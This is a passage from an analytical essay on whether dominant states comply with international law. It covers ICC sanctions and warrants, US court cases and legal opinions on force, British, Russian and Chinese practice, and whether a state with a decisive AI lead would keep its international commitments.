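In 2019 the ICC judges refused to open the Afghanistan investigation. They accepted that the case met the jurisdiction requirements but thought its chances of success were "extremely limited", according to Daily Sabah's *ICC judges deny Afghan war crimes probe* (2019). A human rights lawyer quoted in UPI's *ICC drops investigation of alleged U.S. war crimes in Afghanistan* (2019) said the decision sent the message that "bullying wins". The appeals judges then allowed the investigation despite the threats, and the prosecutor, Karim Khan, set aside the part about alleged American crimes after Biden had lifted the sanctions. The timing therefore does not prove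 that sanctions caused each retreat.

Boston 25 News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026) reports that the latest ruling cites "significant limitations" on the prosecution's ability to investigate and obtain evidence. The United States could create much of this difficulty just by refusing to cooperate, since it held many of the records and witnesses. Prosecutors have appealed. The Straits Times' *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* notes that the ruling does not change the ICC's power to prosecute citizens of non-member states, so it may not satisfy Washington.

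### Sanctions since 2025

President Trump authorised new sanctions in February 2025, after the ICC issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions first applied to Khan and later to judges and other prosecutors. In August 2026 the United States added the ICC's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026).

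On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the sanctions would cripple the court's ability to operate, and added, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026) reports that the Treasury issued four licences for certain dealings, including software and pension payments. The temporary permission for essential services runs until 7 April 2027.

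The earlier sanctions had disrupted the ICC's work. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) reports that some of those targeted lost bank accounts and access to digital services. European banks and insurers also refused business that American law did not clearly forbid, for fear of losing access to the American financial system. La Nación's *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* reports that 13 current and former staff were under sanctions, and that a medical project for victims fell more than a year behind when a partner organisation withdrew.

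Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* reports that the court has replaced Microsoft software with open-source programs and paid staff part of their 2026 salaries in advance, in case the sanctions get worse, and that Japan, its largest contributor, has paid its dues early. Diplomats are discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the court's money. The court also moved its members' annual meeting from New York to The Hague because sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants away.

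At that meeting, the European Union promised "all necessary measures" to protect the ICC but announced no specific ones, according to Infobae's *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar “todas las medidas necesarias”* (2026). The EU's blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. In November the European Parliament voted 438 to 168 for a report urging its use, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to shield global justice system from rising foreign pressure* (2026). A bank forbidden to comply would have to choose between breaking European law and risking its American business.

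Some members want to negotiate and have discussed ending the ICC's power over serving heads of state or over citizens of non-members. Either change would require an amendment to the Rome Statute, which members could not vote on before December 2027. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) warns that such concessions would let Washington decide whom the ICC can prosecute. The organisation's own lawsuit to overturn the sanctions is one of seven in American courts. Human Rights Watch also counts seven countries that decided to leave the ICC in the past year, though it doesn't attribute all of these decisions to American pressure.

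### The Putin warrant

On 17 March 2023 the ICC issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the unlawful deportation of children from occupied Ukraine. Every member state now has a duty to arrest him if he visits.

The warrant soon affected Putin's travel. In August 2023, South Africa, an ICC member, hosted a summit of the BRICS group of large developing countries. South Africa's president warned that arresting Putin would amount to a declaration of war, and Putin took part by video instead. He also stayed away from the 2025 summit in Brazil, and his foreign policy adviser, Yuri Ushakov, cited the ICC as a reason. Sanctions and disapproval of the war had not kept him out of either country, so the warrant probably kept him away. But he could still speak at the summits remotely, and he has visited China, India and the United States, none of which is an ICC member.

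Some ICC members have also received Putin. Mongolia, which depends on Russia for most of its fuel, welcomed him with a guard of honour in September 2024 and argued that he had immunity. ICC judges rejected this argument the following month and reported Mongolia to the other members, but it suffered no serious penalty. Tajikistan has twice failed to arrest him. After the second visit, it gave notice on 20 November 2026 that it was leaving the ICC.

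The warrant has not reversed the deportations. Ukraine says Russia took more than 19,000 children, and it has recovered only a small share of them, often through mediators such as Qatar.

### A tribunal for aggression

Because the ICC cannot try Russians for aggression, Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed on 25 June 2025 to create a special tribunal for the crime. Supporting states need a further agreement to run and fund it. The tribunal can try people in their absence, but it cannot try a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister, so it cannot try Putin, the main suspect, while he remains president. Some governments doubted that a court founded without the Security Council could set aside these officials' personal immunity, so the tribunal's supporters kept that immunity to make the court acceptable to more countries.

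### Protection for an ally

The ICC issued warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024. The charges include using starvation as a weapon in Gaza. Israel is not a member, but Palestine joined in 2015, and the ICC claims jurisdiction over crimes on Palestinian territory.

Israel alone could not have cut the ICC off from dollars and American software. In July 2026 Trump said that Rubio's campaign was not meant to protect Trump himself: "He's trying to defend Bibi [Netanyahu] and various other people" (Anews, *UN defends International Criminal Court as ‘crucial’ for international justice*, 2026).

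Netanyahu has kept visiting the United States, and in April 2025 he went to Hungary, an ICC member that refused to arrest him. In September 2025 his plane took an unusually long route to New York that avoided much of Europe's airspace. France had suggested that he might have immunity because Israel had not joined the ICC. It had taken a firmer position on the warrant for Putin, although Russia is not a member either.

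### The prosecution of Nicolás Maduro

Since American forces seized him in January 2026, Venezuela's former president has faced charges in New York that include drug trafficking, weapons offences and conspiracy to commit torture. The dispute over his immunity has reached its third round of filings, and the court has not ruled. A hearing is due on 17 December 2026, and a trial is set for June 2027 unless the court dismisses the case.

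Maduro's lawyers argue that he was the serving head of state when the Americans captured him and that the charges concern official acts. Orinoco Tribune, which supports Maduro, adds in *US Judge Seals Parts of President Maduro's Sovereign Immunity Filing* that the UN General Assembly had accepted his government's credentials every year since 2019. Prosecutors reply that Washington stopped recognising him in 2019 and that courts should defer to the president's judgement. They also say Venezuela has not claimed immunity for him, according to The Rio Times' *US Prosecutors Say Maduro Has No Immunity* (2026). Venezuela's ambassador did invoke his immunity at the UN two days after his capture, but the government has since worked closely with Washington.

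American precedents favour the prosecution. The Daily Record's *Venezuela’s Maduro to test US courts’ reluctance to apply international law* (2026) notes that courts have repeatedly allowed the trial of defendants whom the government may have captured unlawfully. Courts also rejected the immunity claim of Panama's Manuel Noriega, but Noriega had never formally been president. Maduro had held the title since 2013 and controlled the country, so he has a stronger claim under the *Arrest Warrant* judgment. If non-recognition removed immunity, any government could prosecute a foreign president after declaring him illegitimate.

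The US government is more protective of officials' immunity when the ICC is the prosecutor. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, declared that state consent and officials' immunities were "of paramount importance", according to JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit*. Eleven days later, American prosecutors asked the court in New York to reject Maduro's immunity.

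### Do warrants reach only the weak?

Most of the leaders who have stood trial had already lost power. Serbia sent Slobodan Milošević to a UN tribunal in 2001, after his fall and under the threat of losing American aid. Former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, whose ICC trial opened on 30 November 2026, went to The Hague after falling out with his successor. Kenya's Uhuru Kenyatta appeared before the ICC while in office, in 2014, but the prosecutor dropped the case two months later for lack of evidence. Sudan's Omar al-Bashir stayed in power for ten years after his first ICC warrant, and the country had still not surrendered him years after his overthrow.

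Supporters of the ICC answer that a warrant can restrain a leader even without an arrest. In a 2016 study, the political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found that governments killed fewer civilians after joining the ICC, and that rebel groups seeking legitimacy also showed some restraint. As with other treaties, governments that already meant to behave better may have been more likely to join. The study also provides little evidence about powerful states that refuse to join.

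For those states, the evidence supports only a modest effect. The warrant made travel harder for Putin but did not visibly change how Russia fought. American governments have worked hard to prevent their citizens from being tried in The Hague, which suggests they take the risk seriously, but there is little public evidence that American forces fought differently because of that risk.

A warrant can remain in force after a leader loses power, which may deter some crimes. It may also give a leader who has already committed them a reason to stay in office. No foreign government could press Washington, Moscow or Beijing to surrender a former president the way the United States pressed Serbia. A trial would probably happen only if a new government at home wanted one.

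## When do a powerful state's own institutions hold it to international law?

American presidents have ignored judgments from The Hague, but they generally obey the US Supreme Court. Once a country makes an international rule part of its domestic law, its judges can order the government to follow the rule and its prosecutors can charge officials who break it. Koh described this process as internalisation, and it could restrain even a dominant power that no foreign state can punish.

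### How international rules enter domestic law

Each country decides what effect treaties have in its courts. Dutch judges must set aside a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on all persons. In Britain, a treaty does not change anyone's rights under domestic law until Parliament passes an act to implement it. Parliament can later repeal that act, but the treaty still binds Britain in its relations with other states.

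The United States falls between the two. Under Article VI of its Constitution, treaties are part of "the supreme Law of the Land". But in 1829 Chief Justice John Marshall distinguished treaties that courts can apply without further legislation, which lawyers call self-executing, from those that only promise such legislation. Which kind a treaty is can depend on a single verb. Spain had ceded Florida under a treaty providing that certain land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed", which Marshall took to mean that Congress would confirm them later. Four years afterwards he considered the Spanish text, under which the grants remained confirmed, and decided that courts could apply the provision after all.

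In American courts, a later statute overrides even a self-executing treaty. In 1889 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped Chinese workers from returning to the United States, even though the law contradicted treaties with China. The United States was still violating those treaties under international law, but American judges would not enforce them against Congress.

Customary law has a weaker position. During the war with Spain in 1898, the US Navy captured two Cuban fishing boats and sold them as prizes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1900 that custom protected coastal fishing boats and ordered compensation for the owners. It added that judges should look to custom only where there was no treaty and no controlling decision by the president, Congress or the courts.

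### Presumptions and deference

American judges also use international law to interpret statutes. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that judges should not read an act of Congress as violating international law if any other reading is possible. Congress had banned trade with France, and an American warship had seized the *Charming Betsy*, a schooner whose owner was born in Connecticut but had become a Danish subject. The Court decided that the ban did not cover him. This presumption can limit a president who relies on a vague statute, but Congress can overcome it with clear wording.

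Judges usually give considerable weight to the executive's interpretation of a treaty, and they may decline to decide a foreign policy dispute. They reason that the president has better information and that the country should take a single position abroad. Courts therefore tend to examine the government least closely on questions of war and diplomacy, where a dominant power also has least to fear from other states.

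### Hamdan and the Geneva Conventions

The United States held Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had worked as Osama bin Laden's driver, at Guantanamo Bay. President George W. Bush wanted to try him before a military commission that could exclude him from parts of his trial. In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the commission was unlawful.

In Hamdan v. Rumsfeld, a majority of the US Supreme Court held that the president had to follow the law of war because the statute in which Congress had allowed military commissions referred to it. That law included Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires a "regularly constituted court" with basic guarantees of a fair trial. The majority did not need to decide whether Hamdan could have relied on the conventions alone. It also rejected the administration's argument that Common Article 3 did not cover the conflict with al-Qaeda,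 although the dissenters thought the Court should have deferred to the president on this point.

Besides affecting trials, the ruling gave interrogators reason to fear prosecution, because breaches of Common Article 3 were crimes under an American statute. In July the Pentagon ordered its staff to comply with the article. In September Bush moved fourteen prisoners from secret CIA prisons to Guantanamo and said the ruling had put the future of the agency's programme in question.

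Bush then asked Congress to change the law. In October it authorised a new system of commissions, barred detainees from relying on the Geneva Conventions in court, and reduced the number of breaches of the Conventions that counted as crimes. The following year Bush allowed the CIA to resume some harsh interrogation methods. The Supreme Court had forced the administration to change its conduct and seek new authority, but Congress gave the administration much of what it wanted.

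### Avena and Medellín

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police to tell arrested foreigners that they can contact their consulate. Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice because American police had often failed to do this. In the *Avena* judgment of March 2004, the Court found that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans whom American states had sentenced to death. It ordered the United States to review their convictions and sentences to see whether the violations had affected the outcomes.

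In February 2005, Bush told state courts to comply with the judgment. A week later, his government withdrew from the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue. The administration was thus prepared to carry out this judgment but wanted to prevent similar cases.

José Medellín, one of the 51, was on death row in Texas for the rape and murder of two teenage girls. The Texas courts refused to reconsider his case, and in March 2008 the Supreme Court upheld that refusal, six to three. It agreed that *Avena* bound the United States internationally. But under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member only "undertakes to comply" with judgments, and the majority read this as a promise that governments would act in the future. Congress had passed no law to carry out the judgment, and the president could not create one by memorandum.

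The majority also relied on the American power to veto Security Council enforcement of a judgment, so the veto that protects the United States internationally also weakened the treaty in American courts. The judges reasoned that if those courts had to enforce every judgment automatically, the country would lose an option that the president and Senate had meant to keep.

Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, despite a new order from the International Court of Justice to prevent it. Congress considered legislation but never passed it, and Texas later executed others covered by *Avena*. In Oklahoma, by contrast, the governor had commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51, in 2004, partly because of the judgment.

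Hamdan won because Congress had tied its statute to the law of war, while Medellín lost because no statute gave effect to *Avena*. Medellín's case also shows that domestic institutions can obstruct compliance. President Bush wanted Texas to follow the judgment, but the separation of powers prevented him from forcing the state to comply.

### The 2026 tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump used a 1977 law on economic emergencies to impose tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from nearly every country. He imposed separate tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs. Small businesses and twelve American states sued. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the law did not authorise any tariffs.

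The majority relied on the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. The government conceded that the president had no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the court had to decide whether permission to "regulate" imports included permission to tax them. The judges pointed out that when Congress delegates its power to impose duties, it normally does so explicitly and sets limits. Three of the six also refused to read the law more broadly just because tariffs affect foreign relations.

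The Supreme Court noted that the tariffs applied regardless of existing trade agreements, but it did not strike them down for that reason. Importers could hardly have won on that basis, because the statute that implements the World Trade Organization agreements bars private parties from suing under them. The ruling ended some tariffs that exceeded America's WTO limits, so it brought American conduct closer to compliance with international law, although the Court was not enforcing that law.

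According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the government had collected more than $130 billion from the invalid tariffs. Within hours of the decision, it imposed replacements under another statute. That statute limits tariffs to 15 per cent and 150 days, so the decision still restricted the president. But if Congress had clearly authorised the original tariffs, the same reasoning would have supported them, even if they broke promises the United States had made to its trading partners.

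### The 1989 opinion on the UN Charter

Most decisions about force never reach a judge. The most important legal review often comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. In 1980 the office advised that the FBI could not abduct a fugitive from a foreign country without that country's consent. In June 1989 William Barr, then head of the office, reversed this advice.

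In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of the Federal Bureau of Investigation To Override International Law* (1989), Barr argued that Congress had given the FBI broad powers of investigation and arrest without limiting them to American territory. In his view, the presumption from the *Charming Betsy* did not apply to such a general grant, because Congress must have meant the FBI to have as much freedom as the president it serves. He also thought that the president's duty to enforce American law allowed him to order arrests abroad even without a statute.

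Next, Barr claimed that the president could override customary law. He cited the fishing boats case, which made an exception for controlling executive acts, and a 1986 decision that upheld the indefinite detention of Cuban refugees on that basis. He also argued that custom changes only when states depart from it, so if the president could not break a customary rule, the United States would be "a passive bystander" while other countries made new ones. That is a reasonable description of how custom develops, but it does not explain why the president should be free to ignore a treaty.

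Barr doubted that Article 2(4) of the Charter covered arrests abroad. Even if it did, he thought, it was non-self-executing, which meant that courts could not apply it. He concluded that compliance was a political decision and that the article did not legally bind the president under American law. He did not claim that a violation would be lawful under international law.

That November, Barr and other officials tried to reassure Congress. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), they promised that several agencies would review any proposed seizure so that the president would consider international law and foreign policy first. The department refused to hand over the opinion, and Barr's public summary of it left out the part about the Charter.

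### The duty to execute the laws

Critics answer that Barr confused what courts can enforce with what the president must obey. Just Security's *Maduro Capture Operation and the President's Duty to Faithfully Execute U.N. Charter* points out that many federal laws bind officials even though nobody can sue to enforce them. Article VI of the US Constitution makes all treaties part of the supreme law, and Article II requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". On this view, the president must obey Article 2(4) of the U.N. Charter even if courts cannot enforce it.

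The wording of the Charter also supports the critics. In *Medellín* the majority contrasted "undertakes to comply" with mandatory terms such as "shall" and "must". Article 2(4) uses one of those mandatory terms, since it says members "shall refrain" from force. When the Senate considered the Charter in 1945, it had a letter from the secretary of state describing this obligation as binding. The Truman administration later cited the president's duty to execute the laws when it justified fighting in Korea under the Charter.

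The Justice Department has accepted in court that a treaty can be law even if judges cannot enforce it. After American forces captured Manuel Noriega, the department acknowledged that the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war was "the law of the land" but questioned whether courts could enforce it. Ted Cruz, who argued *Medellín* for Texas, likewise said that all treaties are federal law and that the case was only about enforcement by courts. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee took the same position in 2008.

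Barr's defenders can cite a passage in *Medellín* suggesting that a non-self-executing treaty is not domestic law until Congress implements it. Barr also quoted Louis Henkin as saying that the Constitution does not forbid the president to violate international law, while critics quote Henkin's view that even non-self-executing treaties are law for the president. The critics have the better argument about the Charter's text and history. But when no court will enforce a duty, enforcement depends on Congress and the president's own lawyers, and Barr told those lawyers in his opinion that the duty did not exist.

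### The Venezuela memorandum

Before the raid on Caracas, the National Security Council asked the Office of Legal Counsel only whether American law allowed the president to order the operation, according to quotations published by the Church of the Brethren, a US Christian denomination. The office answered on 23 December 2025 that it did. Its lawyers cited Barr's opinion extensively and said they didn't need to reach a conclusion about international law because it did not restrict the president domestically.

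The government released a redacted version of the memorandum on 13 January 2026, ten days after the raid. In it, the lawyers expressly left open whether the operation was consistent with international law. Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, overstates the memorandum by describing it as finding that the operation was consistent.

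The facts in the memorandum made the raid hard to defend under the Charter. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* points out that the lawyers called the raid a use of force and acknowledged that military commanders had not identified a direct or imminent threat to American forces. The lawyers spent more time on whether the raid would be a war that needed approval from Congress. Earlier opinions had treated ground troops, a preparatory bombardment and the risk of escalation as reasons to seek approval. This plan involved all three, and there were as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route.

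The lawyers advised that Trump "likely could conclude" that the operation was not a war in the constitutional sense. They relied partly on officials' assurances that there was no contingency plan for heavy American losses or unrest in Venezuela, which suggests that an administration could strengthen its legal position by planning less.

The government's lawyers still insisted that American troops follow the laws governing conduct in battle. Just Security suggests a practical reason, which is that under the office's earlier opinions, soldiers are exempt from American laws against killing only if they follow the laws of war. The lawyers therefore set aside a rule that no court was likely to enforce, but kept rules that could affect whether Americans committed a crime.

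Fear of prosecution can also lead officials to seek permissive advice. In 2002 the CIA wanted assurance that its interrogators would not violate the American law that implements the convention against torture. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. Jack Goldsmith, who co-wrote *The Limits of International Law*, withdrew that opinion in 2004 as head of the office. But the Justice Department later declined to prosecute interrogators who had relied on its advice in good faith.

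### Britain before the Iraq War

British ministers could not disregard international law as easily in 2003. Their code of conduct required them to obey it. The head of the armed forces, Michael Boyce, insisted on clear legal advice because Britain had joined the International Criminal Court and he feared his troops might face prosecution.

In January 2003, Michael Wood, the chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, warned that invading Iraq without Security Council approval would be unlawful. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, replied that he noted the advice but did not accept it. The final decision on legality belonged to the attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, a member of the government whom the prime minister had chosen. Goldsmith had also advised against relying on the existing resolutions, but he changed his mind in February.

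Goldsmith's later view depended on Iraq having committed further serious breaches of its obligations. He asked Prime Minister Tony Blair to confirm that it had, and Blair did. The cabinet did not see Goldsmith's longer advice of 7 March, in which he expressed doubts about the case for war. In 2016 an official inquiry led by John Chilcot called the way the government had established a legal basis "far from satisfactory".

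British courts offered no other check. In 2006 the country's highest court accepted that aggression was a crime under customary law, but held that only Parliament could make it a crime in Britain. Unlike the American advice on Venezuela, the legal requirement gave officials an opportunity to stop the war, but it failed because ministers could reject one lawyer's opinion and rely on another's.

### Russia's constitution and its courts

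Russia's 1993 constitution looks more favourable to international law than America's. It makes treaties part of the legal system and gives them priority over ordinary statutes. For years Russia usually paid the compensation that the European Court of Human Rights awarded to individuals. In 2010 it also passed a law to compensate people when courts took too long or officials failed to carry out judgments.

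The government began to close this route as rulings became more demanding. In July 2015 Russia's Constitutional Court decided that the country did not have to enforce a European judgment that conflicted with its constitution. Parliament then gave the court a formal procedure for refusing such judgments. In 2016 the court largely rejected a ruling on prisoners' right to vote. In 2017 it decided that Russia need not pay €1.87 billion to former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company the government had broken up. Constitutional amendments in 2020 confirmed that the constitution takes priority over decisions by international bodies.

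Other countries' courts have also put their constitutions first. In 2014 Italy's constitutional court refused to apply an international judgment that protected Germany from lawsuits over Nazi crimes, but it did so to let victims sue, against its own government's position. Russia's judges protected the state from people it had wronged, and the 2020 amendments made it easier for the president to have such judges removed. Giving treaties a high rank does little if the judges who apply them depend on the government.

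### China's practice

China's constitution does not specify how treaties rank against domestic law. Since the 1980s, Chinese law has given treaties priority over domestic rules in many commercial cases involving foreigners. The civil code that took effect in 2021 omitted the general rule giving treaties priority, but the Supreme People's Court told judges in 2023 to keep applying treaties in such cases. China also revised or abolished many laws and regulations to meet its commitments when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

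These examples show that China can incorporate international rules thoroughly when its leaders want the trade or investment that comes with them. Its courts are much less able to hold the leadership to those rules. They operate under the Communist Party, and in 2017 China's chief justice publicly condemned judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. A foreign relations law passed in 2023 prohibits implementing treaties in ways that harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests.

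In the South China Sea dispute, China's highest court helped the government resist an international ruling. Three weeks after the 2016 award in favour of the Philippines, the Supreme People's Court issued rules affirming its jurisdiction over the seas China claims, including the power to punish foreigners for illegal fishing.

### When domestic enforcement works

Domestic institutions are most likely to hold a powerful state to an international rule when the legislature has put the rule into a clear statute that somebody can use against the government. Hamdan could challenge his trial in court, but Venezuelans had no comparable way to stop the raid on Caracas. The court also has to be independent enough to rule against the government, and the government has to obey the ruling. Criminal penalties can help when there is no lawsuit, because soldiers and officials may refuse an order that could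 send them to prison.

The effect lasts only while the legislature supports it. After *Hamdan*, Congress weakened the protection the prisoner had won. In 2015, however, it restricted American interrogators to the methods in an army manual that prohibits waterboarding. Donald Trump promised during the 2016 campaign to bring waterboarding back. As president he said he would defer to his defence secretary, James Mattis, who opposed it, and there is no public evidence that American forces resumed the practice. Mattis's opposition might have been enough without the statute. But Trump would have needed Congress to repeal the ban or officials willing to break it, and many senators from his own party had voted for it.

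The prohibition of force lacks most of these protections in the United States. No statute makes it a crime for a president to start a war that violates the UN Charter, and judges usually avoid such disputes. Congress could refuse to fund an unlawful war, but the president can veto that restriction, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

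## Would a state with a decisive AI lead keep its international commitments?

Every dominant power so far has needed something from other countries or had reason to fear them. The United States could seize Venezuela's president, but it could not stop Iran from closing the Strait of Hormuz. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could free one country from such limits by giving it a decisive strategic advantage, a lasting ability to secure its preferred outcomes against all other states.

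### How likely is such a lead?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country could gain a decisive lead through superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They think a country that alone had superintelligence could speed up all its military research and develop one new weapon after another before its rivals could counter the first.

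A country with what they call "subnuclear dominance" might be able to destroy a rival's critical infrastructure with a sudden cyberattack, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent that retaliation, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down the missiles that survived its attack. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly give a country a decisive strategic advantage over another nuclear power.

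A decisive military advantage over a nuclear-armed state may not be achievable. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that several difficult technologies would have to work together to make the expected harm from retaliation bearable. They cite one researcher, Coates, who doubts that even sole possession of powerful AI would be enough. China had roughly 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of them and missile defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest, three would still get through. No government could rehearse such an attack, so its leaders would be risking several of their own cities on untested systems.

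The present American lead is also short. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites another researcher's estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The gap in chips may be wider. In November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" in making its own, though he was defending American export restrictions at the time (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

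A seven-month lead is much shorter than the time a country needs to build a nationwide missile defence. But the lead could grow if AI systems did more of the work of improving AI, because the country with the better systems would then improve them faster. A decisive lead is therefore uncertain, but governments may act on the fear of one long before anyone knows whether it is possible.

### The commitment problem

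Suppose a country expects to gain a decisive AI lead and promises its rivals that it won't abuse that lead. The rivals have reason to doubt the promise, because the country will later gain by breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

The political scientist James Fearon used the commitment problem in a 1995 article to help explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would. Robert Powell developed the point in 2006, showing that a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war even if both sides know each other's strength and intentions perfectly.

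Suppose two states are disputing benefits worth 100 units. Ten units arrive this year, and the other 90 arrive after one state has gained a decisive lead. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 15 units in the war, so each can expect 35. Both would prefer a deal that gave 60 to the future leader and 40 to its rival. But the rival can receive at most 10 of its 40 units before the balance shifts. The other 30 depend on the leader's promise, and by then the leader will be able to keep all 90 at little risk. The rival expects about 10 units from the deal and 35 from fighting, so it attacks.

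If a nuclear war destroyed 50 units on each side, fighting would be worth nothing, and the rival would accept its 10. It might still look for a less dangerous way to stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage one another's most threatening AI projects, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Patell and Guest report that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks are.

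The danger of an attack gives the leading state a selfish reason to limit its own freedom of action, much as Ikenberry thought the winners of major wars had. It needs its rivals to believe its promise while they can still hurt it.

### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. This is harder than reassuring them about an ordinary weapon, for two reasons.

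One is the power shift problem, in which the gains from breaking a promise may outgrow any penalty. A trillion-dollar fine would be enormous today but might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made several times larger. In the paper's model, an aggressive state gains V from exploiting its advantage and suffers a penalty m for breaking its word. It keeps its word only if m is at least as large as V. If the penalty is smaller, the aggressive state will make the same promise as a restrained one and break it once it has its advantage, so rivals can't use the promise to tell the two apart.

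The type shift problem is that the leading state's aims may change. A sincere government can lose an election, and officials who never wanted to dominate other countries may change their minds once they can. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice in ten years, even though it had gained no new power that might tempt it to leave. China changes its leaders less often, but changes in their aims are harder for outsiders to see.

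The repeated prisoner's dilemma that sceptics use to explain cooperation supports the same conclusion. In the earlier example, the weight a state had to give the next round to keep an agreement rose from 0.5 to 0.8 when P, its payoff after a breakdown, rose from 1 to 2.5. For an AI leader with a P of 2.9, this threshold would be about 0.95. If P equalled the cooperation payoff of 3, no amount of patience would make the leader comply.

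AI could also raise the payoff from successful cheating. If that payoff were 20 instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.89 with P still at 1, and 0.97 with P at 2.5. The calculation also assumes that there will be a next round, which would not be true for a state that could permanently disarm its partner.

### Which restraints would survive?

Reputation would weaken most as a constraint where the leading state no longer needed willing partners. Patell and Guest point out that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings, and a state with a decisive advantage might not care how others treated it afterwards. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either, especially if the country gained from it. A good reputation would still have some value, since trading with willing countries is easier than ruling them through fear. But Finke notes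 that it is uncertain whether states with advanced AI would keep gaining much from trade with states that lack it.

The threat of nuclear retaliation would constrain the leading state for longer, but it protects few countries. A state with subnuclear dominance would still have to avoid threatening the survival of Russia or China. It would have no such reason to honour a border treaty with a country that had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them. It might therefore keep its most important promises to other great powers and break its promises to everyone else.

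Dependence on foreign supplies is a more practical limit. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exporting them. President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent, but the United States needed the metals and, despite its lead in AI, had to bargain. Within weeks the two countries agreed on a truce. China suspended the new controls, and the United States reduced some tariffs and postponed an export restriction of its own. This restraint may not last, because governments try to remove such weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States make more advanced chips at home, which would protect it from a crisis over Taiwan but also leave it freer to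 ignore its suppliers.

Domestic law would also have gaps. Patell and Guest discuss proposals to make American presidents consult Congress before using force. A 2014 bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. Such a bill might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can already limit notice of covert action to eight congressional leaders. The president's lawyers have also advised that the UN Charter does not bind him under American law.

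A less obvious but possibly more important loss is that fewer people would be in a position to refuse a criminal order if AI systems could carry out more of the operation. AI systems have no fear of prison to make them refuse.

The expectation that the lead will end is probably the strongest restraint. Suppose the leader in the game above loses nothing from a breakdown during its lead (P is 3), but P falls back to 1 once its rivals catch up. If it cheats, it gains 2 units at once and loses 2 in every round after its lead ends. With d as the weight it gives the next round and k as the number of rounds the lead lasts, including the round in which it cheats, it does at least as well by complying when

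d^k ≥ 1 − d.

The threshold is about 0.75 for a lead of five rounds, 0.84 for ten rounds, and 0.89 for twenty. So a leader that expects rivals to catch up can still have reason to keep its word. Its promises are also easier to believe, because they need to hold only until rivals catch up. But a temporary lead can also be dangerous, because a leader that expects to lose its advantage, and fears what its rivals will do with theirs, may decide to use its own while it can.

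### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The closest historical precedent for a state with such a lead is the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons, from its first nuclear test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

The United States did not use the bomb to force the Soviet Union to disarm or to leave eastern Europe, although some people, including the usually pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening war while it still could. Law played at most a small part in American restraint. The country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and around 50 two years later, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. NSC 68, a government strategy paper from 1950, rejected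 a preventive war on similar grounds and added that many Americans would find it repugnant.

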